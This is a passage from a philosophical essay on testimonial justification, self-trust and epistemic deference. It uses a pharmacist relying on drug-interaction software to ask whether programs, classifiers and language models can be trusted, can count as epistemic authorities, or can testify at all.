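2. A rational source is presumably a source of truth, because such a being has perception, memory and reasoning that mostly lead to true beliefs and help to correct false ones.
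3. So an intelligible message is presumably true, and a hearer may accept it unless she has reason not to.

Liars are a problem for the second step because lying is often rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anybody's interests. A liar goes against that function even when lying serves his own interests, so in one respect he is not fully rational. A hearer may presume that a speaker is rational in this respect unless there is a special reason for suspicion.

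Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that this argument establishes it. Even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, it doesn't follow that rational beings do so reliably, because many things fail at their function most of the time. Camouflage may save only a few of the animals that have it, and a rabbit's alarm system can keep enough rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. Graham also points out that Burge's argument relies on perception, since much of what people tell us is something they saw. Burge once thought that perception is by its nature reliable in normal conditions, but he gave that up in 2003, and it is hard to see how reports of what people saw could have a better guarantee of reliability than perception itself. Finally, Graham distinguishes the function of supporting truth whatever one's interests from the function of presenting truth to others,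 since a hermit could reason flawlessly and tell nobody anything.

If Graham is right, the Acceptance Principle may be true only because of the way people happen to live together. That would be enough for someone who asks a stranger for directions. It would help someone with a question about software much less, because a fact about how people talk to one another is not evidence about programs.

It is not clear that Burge's argument covers the program either. He means it to cover any rational source, and Graham remarks that the source could be a Martian or an intelligent blob. If the pharmacist's program is not rational, its "yes" might still come indirectly from a rational source, the pharmacologists who entered the data. This is plausible for a program that displays a sentence somebody wrote, but less so for a chatbot that composes a sentence nobody wrote or believed. Burge did later extend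 his view to computer-aided proofs in mathematics.

Whatever its range, the principle has an "unless" clause, and reasons for self-doubt can fall under it. A pharmacist with a fever who has misread three labels this morning can no longer assume that she has understood the screen correctly. Burge therefore rejects the strong reading, but his view is compatible with the middle one.

### Fricker's charge of gullibility

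One common argument for a default right to trust is that people learn a great deal from one another, even though nobody can independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy. On this argument, if we do learn from speakers, we must have a right to trust them without confirmation.

Fricker rejects the claim that confirmation is impossible. She agrees that nobody could check testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, but as a local reductionist she asks only for checks on individual speakers, which are often possible. Without the argument from impossibility, she thinks a default right looks like "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Every competent speaker knows that people lie and make mistakes, and if a good share of assertions are false, it is not rational to believe something merely because someone asserted it.

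Fricker's alternative is less strict than this sounds. A speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she says it sincerely and is competent on the matter, and the hearer must monitor both. He need not investigate her, as long as he would notice signs of insincerity or incompetence if there were any. He does most of this monitoring unconsciously. Without such signs, he may assume she is sincere, and that she is competent on everyday matters such as her name or what she had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, he needs to know something specific about her competence.

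Fricker thinks that non-reductionists who add a duty to watch for defeaters concede the argument, since watching a speaker for signs that she is untrustworthy is hardly different from assessing her. In practice, though, the two sides may reach similar verdicts. Suppose a stranger on a bus says that two medicines are safe together. Fricker would say that you shouldn't believe this without knowing more about him. Burge could agree, because you know that strangers on buses are often wrong about medicines, and that seems to be a stronger reason not to accept what he says.

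The pharmacist's program gives her much less to monitor than a speaker does. It has no tone of voice, and drug interactions are not an everyday matter, so on Fricker's view she would need specific knowledge of what the program is good at. She might look to its record, but Fricker considers a record second best to understanding why a speaker said what she said. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that learned to expect food from the man who fed it every day, until he wrung its neck. Fricker remarks that the chicken should have interpreted its feeder. The pharmacist can't interpret a drug program if it has no motives, but she can ask how people built and tested it.

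Fricker also accepts that a hearer who has assessed a speaker usually cannot list the cues he used, but says he must be able to defend his verdict by citing his knowledge that he can tell about that kind of thing. This requires a belief about his own powers of judgment, which comes close to the strong reading. Most adults can meet the requirement when they assess people, because they have had decades of practice and have found out often enough whether they were right, but the new pharmacist has no comparable experience with software.

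But a hearer who would notice the warning signs is not gullible, even if he has never considered whether he would. To rule out blind trust, it is enough that people are in fact sensitive to signs of trouble. Fricker asks for more because she thinks that a knower must be able to defend what she knows. The objection from children gives some reason to doubt that view.

### Mary and the clock

Christensen and Kornblith reject Burge's comparison between a hearer and a mathematician reading a proof. Suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben later gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his justification for believing that the sign is there. But a student who proves Pythagoras's theorem with the help of a diagram keeps her justification even if she learns that she hallucinated the diagram. The cases differ because Ben's justification depends on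 somebody actually having told him about the sign, which he knows only from hearing Mary.

Christensen and Kornblith then compare two ways Ben might learn that it is three o'clock: Mary might tell him, or he might look at a clock. In both cases he perceives something that represents the time by convention, and he forms the belief without first reasoning about how reliable Mary or clocks are. Burge thought the cases differ because the link between words and what they are about involves a mind. Christensen and Kornblith answer that the link between a clock's display and the time similarly involves the clock, and that Burge has given no reason to put minds outside the ordinary order of causes. If hearing plays no part in justifying Ben's belief when Mary speaks, they see no way to avoid saying the same about a biologist's eyesight when she studies a virus through an electron microscope.

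Burge has since agreed that beliefs from testimony always rest partly on perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he changed his mind because of a difficulty that none of his critics had identified. His concession doesn't support the strong reading, because nobody in this dispute thinks that Ben must assess himself before he can learn the time. If anything, the comparison supports treating speakers and devices alike, since Ben's two beliefs seem to be justified in much the same way.

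Another of their examples is harder to explain with the middle reading alone. Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Each originally had good reasons for believing this but has forgotten them, and the memory has survived only because it fits with their other beliefs about Vikings. Sophie got those other beliefs from an excellent course. Sam got his from a crackpot's book, which claims, for example, that the Vikings invented the electric light bulb. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief about Columbus is justified and Sam's is not, although Sam's memory may be excellent and he may have no reason to question it.

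A pharmacist could be in Sam's position. Perhaps she remembers that the program did well last year, but the memory has lasted only because it fits with a sales brochure she believed uncritically. She meets the middle requirement, since she knows of no reason to doubt her judgment, yet her belief may still be unjustified. The problem is the quality of the beliefs that support it. A favourable self-opinion would not fix that, and Sam presumably has one.

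### Reliabilism about instruments

Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, separates explanations of a hearer's justification that appeal to her reasons from those that appeal to the reliability of the processes that form her belief. Reliabilists give the latter kind, and they can apply it to instruments without much adjustment. In "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006), Ernest Sosa treats justification from instruments and from testimony as similar in kind and explains both by reliability. A child who has learned to read a good thermometer knows the temperature even if she has never thought about thermometers or about herself.

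Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, gives different answers for people and for mechanisms about which process has to be reliable. He thinks that when you believe what a person tells you, the process that produced your belief extends into the speaker. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, explains this to mean that the thinking that went into the testimony counts when we assess how reliable your belief is. But Goldberg does not extend the process into a clock or any other mere mechanism.

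If he is right, we should assess the pharmacist's belief by looking at what she does with programs, and the result depends on how we describe what she does. Suppose a hospital has ten drug programs, all used equally often. Nine are right 99 percent of the time and one is right 60 percent of the time. A pharmacist who believes whichever program is on her screen will be right about 95 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951). A colleague who can spot the bad program and refuses to use it will be right 99 percent of the time. When both are looking at a good program, a reliabilist could say that they are equally justified, because that program is right 99 percent of the time. Or the reliabilist could say that the colleague is better justified, because her way of using programs is more reliable.

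On the latter description, skill in judging programs matters a good deal, but in the same way that good eyesight does. The colleague's beliefs are true more often because she can spot the bad program, and they would be true just as often if she had never noticed this skill. So even a reliabilist who cares about the user's judgment does not need the strong reading. Critics raise other objections, including that reliabilism seems to let people certify a gauge from its own readings, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

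Sosa himself gives self-assessment a role in a more complex, reflective form of knowledge, according to a review of his later book *Knowing Full Well* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. To have this knowledge, a person must get things right in a way that derives from her own assessment of her chances of success. Someone who reads a good thermometer without a thought has ordinary knowledge of the temperature. She knows it "full well" if she also competently judges that she is likely to get it right by reading this thermometer in this light.

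This brings Sosa close to Lehrer, who also reserves a superior kind of knowledge for people who can tell that their information is correct. They disagree about what to say of people who can't. Ordinary knowledge is enough for many purposes, and nobody needs to know full well that it is raining. We might want more from a pharmacist who is about to hand over a dangerous medicine. Fricker notes that when a mistake would be serious, people are less willing to take a speaker's word without checking her credentials. But that is a reason for the pharmacist to check the program more carefully, and only sometimes a reason to assess herself.

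### Computational reliabilism

You can easily test a thermometer by putting it in melting ice. A large program is harder to test, partly because it is opaque. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. No one can go through every step of a large computation. Humphreys concluded that people would have to stop demanding to see inside the computation and look for some other reason to believe its output.

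Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018. On this view, an output is justified if a reliable process produced it, and that process includes the program's design, testing and maintenance as well as the calculation itself. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* sorts the signs of such a process into three types of "reliability indicator". Technical indicators concern the program's performance, such as its error rate and how well it copes with new conditions. Scientific indicators concern the concepts and theories that its makers built into it. Social indicators concern how scientists and the public have received it after trials, attempts to replicate its results, and open debate.

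A program that checks for drug interactions might do well on the technical indicators if it gives the right answer for thousands of pairs of medicines whose combined effects are already known. It would do badly on the scientific indicators if its makers had counted only interactions that put people in hospital and ignored those that stop a medicine from working. Hospitals that tried the program and published their complaints would contribute to the social indicators.

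Durán's examples show why he wants more than a good success rate. In 2016 and 2017, Wu and Zhang described a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a claimed accuracy of about 95 percent. It contained no theory of what leads people into crime, and its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial features between one set of photographs and another. Durán thinks its users would be relying on the wrong indicator. NarxCare, a program that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing the program had considered whose medicines they were, so an indicator was missing.

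Humphreys thought errors like these refute reliabilism about computers. If a face-recognition program with a superb record identifies an innocent person as the culprit, its success rate barely changes, but he held that we should stop calling the program reliable. The software reused in the Ariane 5 rocket had worked well on the Ariane 4, so it was reliable by a simple count of successes. The Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch, when a number was too large for the space allotted to it.

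Durán agrees that such errors are a serious challenge, but he doesn't think that each one should cost a program its good name. His advice depends on what went wrong:

- If the error may have been a freak, run the program again under similar conditions. When the same serious error comes back, it is very unlikely to be bad luck.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, suspend judgment until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
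- If people were relying on the wrong indicator, they must replace it once a better one is available to them.
- If an indicator was missing, the relevant community must debate the output, and its verdict may override the other indicators.

The advice to run the program again has limits. A rocket that has blown up can't be relaunched, and a program with a persistent error in its data will give the same wrong answer every time. Rerunning it helps the pharmacist only if she already has some way of knowing that the answer is wrong. A community can argue about a missing indicator in Kathryn's case, but only after somebody has noticed that she isn't a drug user. Durán admits that giving communities this role is "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology".

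### Who judges the indicators?

Trusting a program may still seem to require self-trust, because someone has to rely on her own judgment to decide which indicators matter and whether the program does well on them.

A strict reliabilist will say that this confuses having a justified belief with showing that one has it, the confusion Alston found in Lehrer. If the process behind the program's "yes" is reliable, the pharmacist's belief is justified whether or not anyone has looked at the indicators. The indicators matter to people who want to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán's version is a little less strict. His rule for replacing an indicator applies when a better one is available to the person concerned, and it depends on how she evaluates it. He also notes that Humphreys never explained how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one, and he assumes that the relevant community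 can recognize the difference. So his theory needs people who exercise judgment, as the weak reading requires.

It is also easy to construct an example that supports the middle reading. Suppose a hospital committee once approved a program like Wu and Zhang's because it was 95 percent accurate, and is now considering a drug program. Its members have reason to doubt their sense of which indicators matter. They should address that doubt before relying on their verdict, perhaps by bringing in someone who would have objected the first time.

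On the strong reading, every committee would need a justified belief that it judges programs well, even if it has had no such embarrassment. It might get this belief by comparing its past approvals with what happened afterwards, but its members would have to judge that comparison too, and decide which failures to count. A defender of the strong reading can reply, as Sellars did about observation, that the members need not finish this work in advance, because their record and their judgment can support each other. That position is possible, but computational reliabilism doesn't commit anyone to it. A reliabilist can say that a committee with good judgment makes the process reliable, even if it has never inspected its own record.

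The pharmacist is not on the committee. She has not read the validation study and would not know what it left out. She believes the program is good because the hospital says so, so she is relying on testimony about a technical subject. Burge would let her accept it unless she has a reason for doubt. Fricker would want her to know something about the committee's competence. If the committee did its work well, a reliabilist can count her belief as justified in her first week, even though she has no view of how well she judges software. At another hospital, where the committee did its work badly, a new pharmacist with the same training may read the same "yes" with the same confidence. Neither pharmacist can tell from her screen whether her hospital's committee did its work well.

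## Whether trust in oneself extends to other people and to machines

Both of these pharmacists take a committee's word that their program is good. Like everyone else, they also trust themselves, relying on what they see on the screen and what they remember from their training. Some philosophers argue that trusting oneself in this everyday way commits a person to trusting other people, because other people are so much like her. If these philosophers are right, trust in others rests on self-trust in a way that Lehrer's theory did not describe. The pharmacist would only need to be consistent, and would not need a favourable belief about herself as a premise.

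Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), starts from the claim that nobody can show their own faculties to be reliable without using them, which widens Alston's point about the senses. Descartes tried to prove that God exists and would not let him go wrong about what he perceived clearly, but he had to rely on clear perception to follow the proof. Foley thinks modern attempts fail in the same way. Someone may argue from a theory of truth or meaning that most of our beliefs must be true, but she has to trust the reasoning that led her to the theory.

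Foley doesn't conclude that self-trust is irrational. He says that a person who wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs can make sure they would stand up to her own most careful criticism. This doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are true, since a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, might have beliefs that pass the test.

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, accepts that we may start out by trusting ourselves, but finds Foley's account of why rather thin. She adds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. We have to use our own faculties to believe anything at all, so we can't be at fault for using them. Fricker calls reliance without evidence "epistemic faith" and thinks everyone's reliance on themselves contains some of it.

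### From oneself to others

Foley distinguishes three attitudes to other people's opinions. Suppose a stranger walks into the pharmacy and says the road outside is closed. An *egotist*, who takes nobody's word for anything, goes to look for himself. An *egoist* believes the stranger only if he has evidence that the stranger is reliable on the matter, for example that the stranger has just come from that direction. A *universalist* believes the stranger unless there is a reason not to.

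Foley defends universalism on two grounds. The first is that human beings in all times and places have had broadly the same intellectual faculties. The second is that their beliefs have a shared origin. We pick up our early beliefs from parents, siblings and teachers without much thought, and form later beliefs against that background. The people around us have mostly learned from the same sources and believe many of the same things. Foley argues that someone who trusts her own faculties and opinions risks inconsistency if she refuses to trust other people whose faculties and opinions have so much in common with hers.

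This universalism is more modest than Burge's Acceptance Principle, which was supposed to hold wherever there are rational speakers. Foley's two grounds are facts we have learned about human life, so they would not press someone who lived among very different creatures to trust them. The trust is also only a starting point, and evidence that a particular person is unreliable can defeat it.

Linda Zagzebski bases her argument on the consistency requirement. In her version, which Fricker quotes, a person has a general trust in herself and accepts that she should treat like cases alike. She has discovered that other normal, mature people have the same natural desire for truth and the same general powers. She is therefore committed to a general trust in them. Zagzebski writes that "the default position is trust, not distrust".

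### What a similarity has to explain

Fricker rejects both arguments. She first supposes that the person believes her own faculties are reliable, and looks for a principle that would carry her from there to the reliability of others. The most obvious bridging principle is:

> If my faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone sufficiently similar to me in the respects that matter to reliability.

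This is hard to deny, but it doesn't pick anybody out. If the similarity that matters is simply having reliable faculties, the principle tells us that reliable people are reliable. To be of use it has to mention other features, which we can recognize independently:

> If certain features of mine explain why I am reliable, then anyone else who has those features is very probably reliable too.

A person's own reliability gives her reason to trust others only if they share what explains it. A pharmacist who is reliable about drug interactions may also be left-handed, but that gives her no reason to trust left-handed people about drugs. Her degree in pharmacology probably does explain her reliability, so she has some reason to trust other people with the same degree. But she had to find out what explains her reliability and who else has it, and she might have found that hardly anyone does.

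Fricker finds it entirely implausible that we could know, before having any evidence, that if I am reliable, so is every normal member of my species. Fricker rejects the same claim about every rational being. Knowing either principle in this way would be quicker than investigating whether others are reliable.

She then applies the explanatory principle to Foley's grounds. Normal people have similar basic equipment, but they train and use it very differently, and Fricker thinks these differences determine how reliable they are. She concedes that almost everybody is reliable about mundane matters, such as the fact that they have a body, but people rarely tell each other such things. We want to know whether to believe someone about what happened at an important meeting, or which laptop is the best value, and the fact that someone is human gives us little reason to trust them on those subjects.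 The shared origin of beliefs gives slightly more reason for trust, but only in people who went to one's own school or belong to one's own profession, not in strangers in general.

Trusting other people often doesn't require comparing them with oneself. Fricker can trust her doctor because she knows the doctor went to an excellent medical school, even though Fricker has no diagnostic skill to compare with the doctor's. She also expects people who have lived in Australia to know about its weather, and this expectation doesn't depend on her own reliability.

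There is another version of the argument, for people who rely on their faculties without having any opinion about how reliable they are. It uses a different principle:

> If you trust your own faculties, you should trust those of anyone whose faculties are relevantly similar.

Fricker compares this to a teacher who isn't sure whether stealing from the stationery cupboard deserves punishment. If she punishes one child, in fairness she must also punish the others who did the same, even if punishing the first was a mistake. Similarly, someone who treats her own faculties as reliable might have to treat similar faculties as reliable too, whether or not they are.

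Fricker thinks this principle is wrong, because we have no choice about relying on ourselves. Someone running from a predator may have to cross a rotten-looking bridge. If she survives, she can consistently refuse to cross similar bridges when nothing is chasing her. Fricker also asks why like cases should be treated alike. It matters in the classroom because the teacher owes the children fairness, but nobody has grounds for complaint if I accept a chocolate one day and refuse one the next. Perhaps we owe it to other people to respect their opinions, but Fricker holds that this would be a moral reason, which is no evidence that the opinions are true.

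The bridge example seems less convincing when the person has already concluded that someone else is as reliable as she is. Suppose she adds up a bill and gets £43, while a friend she thinks is just as good at sums gets £53. She had to rely on her own arithmetic to get £43, but that hardly gives her a reason to prefer it now. This supports Foley, but it doesn't establish universalism, because it depends on what she knows about her friend's arithmetic, which an egoist could also use.

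Fricker herself holds that people use their faculties to build a picture of the world, including which people know about which things. Self-trust comes first on this view, but only on the weak reading, since we have to use our own eyes and judgment to find out whom to believe.

### The person who uses the faculties

So far, self-trust has meant relying on one's own faculties, but Dormandy thinks it requires more. On her account, trusting someone means relying on them to do what you need because they care about you or about that need, and also expecting them to do their best. She argues that both attitudes make sense towards oneself. The pharmacist can care about getting the answer right, and can reproach herself if she reads carelessly. A child who does the least homework he can get away with relies on his own mind, but he doesn't trust himself in Dormandy's sense.

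Dormandy points out that Foley and Zagzebski also seem to need the richer sense. When critics worry that self-trust will make people dogmatic, Foley appeals to critical self-reflection and Zagzebski to conscientiousness, neither of which eyesight or memory can supply.

She also argues that trusting oneself works better than just relying on oneself. People who care about knowing something and hold themselves to a standard have more motivation to look carefully. Being treated as trustworthy also tends to make people more trustworthy, and she thinks this can happen even when people treat themselves that way. It is plausible that self-trust makes people try harder, but less clear that it makes them more accurate, since a pharmacist can hold herself to a high standard and still be mistaken about whether she has met it.

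If Dormandy is right, only part of self-trust could extend to a machine. A drug program, unlike another person, can't care about a question or accept an obligation to answer it well, so the pharmacist could at most rely on it the way she relies on her own faculties.

### A calculator, a classifier and a language model

Foley, Zagzebski and Fricker wrote about people, so whether trust in oneself extends to machines is a separate question. The answer depends largely on the machine.

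A calculator has little in common with the person using it. To multiply 17 by 24, she might work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. The calculator gets 408 by switching circuits on and off. If it worked more like her, it might sometimes forget to carry a digit, and she would have less reason to use it. Its designers learned the same arithmetic she did, but she doesn't need to know that. She can test the calculator on problems whose answers she knows. This uses her own arithmetic as a check, which is different from arguing that the calculator must be reliable because it is like her.

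The shared origin looks more important for a diagnostic classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. One might learn to find tumours on chest X-rays from 100,000 images that radiologists had labelled. Its faculties may still be unlike theirs. For example, some of its success might come from responding to a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on images, which no radiologist looks for. But its standard for what counts as a tumour came from radiologists, as a trainee's does.

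A program that learns from people's judgments also learns their mistakes. If the radiologists who labelled its training images regularly overlooked one kind of tumour, the program would learn to overlook it too. A radiologist with the same training would miss the same tumours, so the program would agree with her when both were wrong. Using labels based on biopsies or on what later happened to the patients would probably improve the program. She would then have more reason to trust it, even though it had less in common with her opinions.

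She could still try Fricker's explanatory principle. Perhaps she knows that she became good at spotting a certain tumour by seeing thousands of confirmed cases, and infers that a program trained on thousands of confirmed cases will be good at it too. This is a sensible guess, but it assumes that practice affects a program as it affects a person. She would have to test the program to find out, and once she had the results she would no longer need the analogy. Her patient can't make the comparison because he can't read X-rays, which puts him in the same position as Fricker with her doctor.

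A language model trained on human writing is the best candidate for Foley's argument. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the leading models routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Researchers have also proposed using such models in place of human participants in social science experiments. But this may be the wrong kind of similarity for the argument. The test measures how closely a machine's conversation resembles a person's, including in its mistakes, so a judge could easily identify a machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers. It also isn't obvious that a model has the natural desire for truth that Zagzebski's version of the argument mentions.

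Foley writes that our belief systems are "saturated with the opinions of others". This describes a language model better than it describes any person, but there are several reasons to doubt that such saturation supports trust in the model.

What people write is not a fair sample of what they believe. Fricker makes a similar point about speech, arguing that people sometimes lie, and that they mostly say things surprising enough to be worth saying, which are more likely to be false than the dull beliefs they keep to themselves. Writing also includes novels and advertisements. So even if my beliefs and my neighbours' are mostly true, it doesn't follow that a model trained on our writing has mostly picked up truths.

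The model's training text also comes from people who disagree. An astronomer and an astrologer could each say that the model learned from people like them, but they can't both be entitled to conclude that it is right about the planets.

Agreement is also less informative when both answers come from the same source. Suppose the pharmacist learned from a textbook that two medicines are safe together, and a language model trained on the same textbook gives the same answer. If the textbook is wrong, they are both wrong, even though the model's answer may feel to her like independent confirmation.

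Finally, after these models learn from text, developers train them further, for instance by rewarding good answers. Some of what makes a model good at a subject may therefore have no counterpart in its user's education. When a model is much better than its user at mathematics, her own reliability at mathematics can't justify her trust in it.

This leaves the ordinary method, which is to find out whether the source is reliable, and that isn't easy with a chatbot either. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new kind of challenge.

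### Letting an authority's answer replace one's own reasons

A machine that is better than its user raises the separate question of how much weight she should still give her own opinion. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is better placed than she is to get the truth in some field. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that the difference has to be substantial, so a person who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for one who is right 78 percent. An authority needn't be an expert. A grandmother who knows how fish breathe can be an authority for her grandchild without knowing much about fish.

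Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should preempt one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being added to them. Suppose the program flags two medicines as dangerous together, and the pharmacist vaguely remembers a lecturer saying that they are harmless. If she treats the program as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, she doesn't weigh the memory against the output. She may still remember what the lecturer said, but her belief should no longer depend on it.

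The main argument for deferring fully to a program is based on track records and comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. When a program is right more often than its user, she can match its record by always following it. If she sometimes lets her own reasons overrule it, she loses some of that advantage. Moving only partway toward the program's answer has the same drawback. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz gives an example in which an authority is 78 percent confident of something that I have reasons to doubt. If I mix my doubts with the authority's view, I end up below 78 percent, further from the better-placed party's figure.

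The argument is persuasive when the authority has already taken my reasons into account, or when I have no significant ones. Popowicz notes that a layperson has no evidence about quarks that would be new to the physicist Peter Higgs. But a patient knows things about his symptoms that his doctor doesn't. Jäger describes how the philosopher Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but the instructor seems not to have known what the calculations were based on, and they may have been good.

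Dormandy has an argument of this kind, which Jäger reports. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes *p*, and let *r* be a further reason of my own for believing it. Then *p* can be more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone:

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*).

This holds as long as *r* still makes *p* more likely once I know *a*. It may not if the authority has already relied on *r*, and defenders of preemption say that I would then be counting the same reason twice. Whether *r* adds support for *p* depends on what the authority knew, which I often can't find out.

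In Zagzebski's account, preemption still depends on the user's judgment about when to defer. I should take someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing her is more likely to give me the truth than trying to work it out myself. The pharmacist therefore has to assess herself and conclude that she would do worse than the program. The program's answer can replace her opinion about the two medicines, but not her judgment that the program is more likely to be right, because that judgment is her reason for deferring. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing it on its authority.

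None of this amounts to the strong reading. Under Zagzebski's rule, the pharmacist must make the comparison conscientiously, and a person can do that without also believing that she is good at such comparisons.

She may also get it wrong. Jennifer Lackey objects that somebody who grew up among terrorists or white supremacists may conscientiously choose one of their leaders as an authority, and that preemption would then require her to set aside any doubts she has. Jäger answers that such a leader isn't a real authority, because he isn't better placed to get the truth. He admits that this doesn't help with the practical problem of people picking the wrong authorities. It wouldn't help the pharmacist whose hospital has approved a bad program either.

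### Artificial authorities

Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would probably exclude most computers. Rico Hauswald argues that we should allow for artificial epistemic authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, places him among those who think that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees that some systems may qualify, because people use their advice much as they would use an expert's, and in some narrow fields the systems make fewer errors than experts do. Users can't follow how the systems reach their results, but laypeople usually can't follow experts either. Lange even thinks that this counts against the theories that require beliefs, since some systems already seem to be authorities without having any. That argument is a little quick, because someone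 who holds such a theory could say that these systems are very good instruments, and that it is often wise to rely on what an instrument shows.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against Hauswald, both about large language models. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", where "bullshit" is used as philosophers use it, following Harry Frankfurt, to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. The second is that they can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the article's title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines.

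A thermometer can be accurate without caring about the truth. Similarly, if developers have trained a model so that its answers are usually true, its user can do well by believing them whether or not the model cares. Mizrahi's point about responsibility has more force if being an authority includes answering for what one says than if an authority is only a source that is better placed to find the truth.

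*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) offers a compromise. On this view, an AI system cannot be an expert by itself because it lacks the necessary understanding. But a person who has learned to make a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The patient at the counter would then be trusting the pharmacist and her program together, and her skill in using the program would help make the pair trustworthy.

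### When to stop deferring

Even where a system does qualify as an authority, Lange thinks that preemption is the wrong response. The usual objections to it become more serious with AI. A user who is impressed by a system's success rate may assume that it has already considered whatever she knows. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing to put in its place. Lange proposes that an output should count as a contributory reason, which the user adds to the reasons she already has. She should defer to a recognized authority by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four conditions:

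- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

All four require some judgment from the user, although Lange doesn't compare them in this respect. Suppose the program's makers tested it only on adults, and the pharmacist has a prescription for a child. She has to notice the mismatch, unless the hospital has set the program to refuse such questions. If she learns about recurring errors from someone else's notice, she mainly has to decide whether to believe it. If the standard handbook contradicts the program, she must judge whether the handbook is about as reliable as the program,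 though the hospital could settle that in advance by telling its staff which to follow.

Handling new evidence depends much more on the clinician's own judgment. Suppose a patient mentions that he drinks a litre of grapefruit juice every day. She has to see that this might matter and form some idea of whether the program allowed for it. Nobody can do that for her in advance, because nobody else knew what the patient would say. It is harder still because she can't look inside the program to see what it considered.

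Lange sees an advantage in his account because it keeps experts thinking, which makes them less likely to lose their skills. He accepts that few current systems easily meet the requirements for an authority. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

Lange's account may be closer to preemption than he suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and he doesn't say how much weight her own reasons should have. If she has a weak reason that the program has probably taken into account, his rule seems to lead to the same result as Zagzebski's. The two rules differ mainly when she knows something that the program may not have taken into account.

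The conditions also all concern the system, the question or the evidence, and none mentions a reason to doubt the user. Suppose the pharmacist overrode the program forty times last year because she thought it had missed something, and later checks showed that the program was right in thirty-six of those cases. Today she again thinks it has missed something. Lange could say that the pharmacist's evidence was usually not the kind the program would plausibly have overlooked, but the pharmacist thought it was every time, and she thinks so now. On the middle reading, her record is a reason to doubt her judgment on this point. Until she has an answer to that doubt, she shouldn't overrule the program on her judgment alone, and would do better to ask a colleague what the program might have missed.

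## Whether a computer can testify, and who is responsible if it cannot

If the pharmacist asks a colleague what the program might have missed, the colleague vouches for her answer. If the colleague was only guessing, the pharmacist can blame her, and they share responsibility for what the pharmacist believed. A thermometer can't vouch for its reading or share responsibility for it, so when the reading is wrong, the responsibility lies with whoever read it, the company that made the thermometer, or the hospital that put it on the ward. If the program is more like the thermometer than the colleague, the pharmacist bears more of the responsibility herself, and she may seem to have more reason to ask how well she judges programs.

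*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) illustrates the difference with a father, Sam, whose thermometer shows that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C. The makers may have assured him that their thermometers are generally reliable, but they have told him nothing about his daughter. On Goldberg's view, only Sam is responsible for his belief about her temperature, and that belief is only as good as his own grounds for relying on the thermometer. By contrast, when Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she assures him of that specific claim.

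### The view that only persons testify

Most philosophers of testimony would class the program with the thermometer, as an instrument rather than a testifier. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions about testifiers. A testifier must intend to tell people things, be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and be able to betray the trust people place in it. Computers seem to meet none of these conditions. Goldberg remarked that if a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer.

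Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", and in her talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) she applied the label to Siri and ChatGPT. She concedes that a traveller who discovers a machine is reading out the departure times still has her basis for believing them. What matters to Fricker is that the announcement passes on something known.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think a language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model trained further to be correct may meet it, but people still can't sanction the model. If a user complains, the developers may adjust it, but that seems more like recalibrating a scale than reprimanding a colleague who has a reputation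 to lose.

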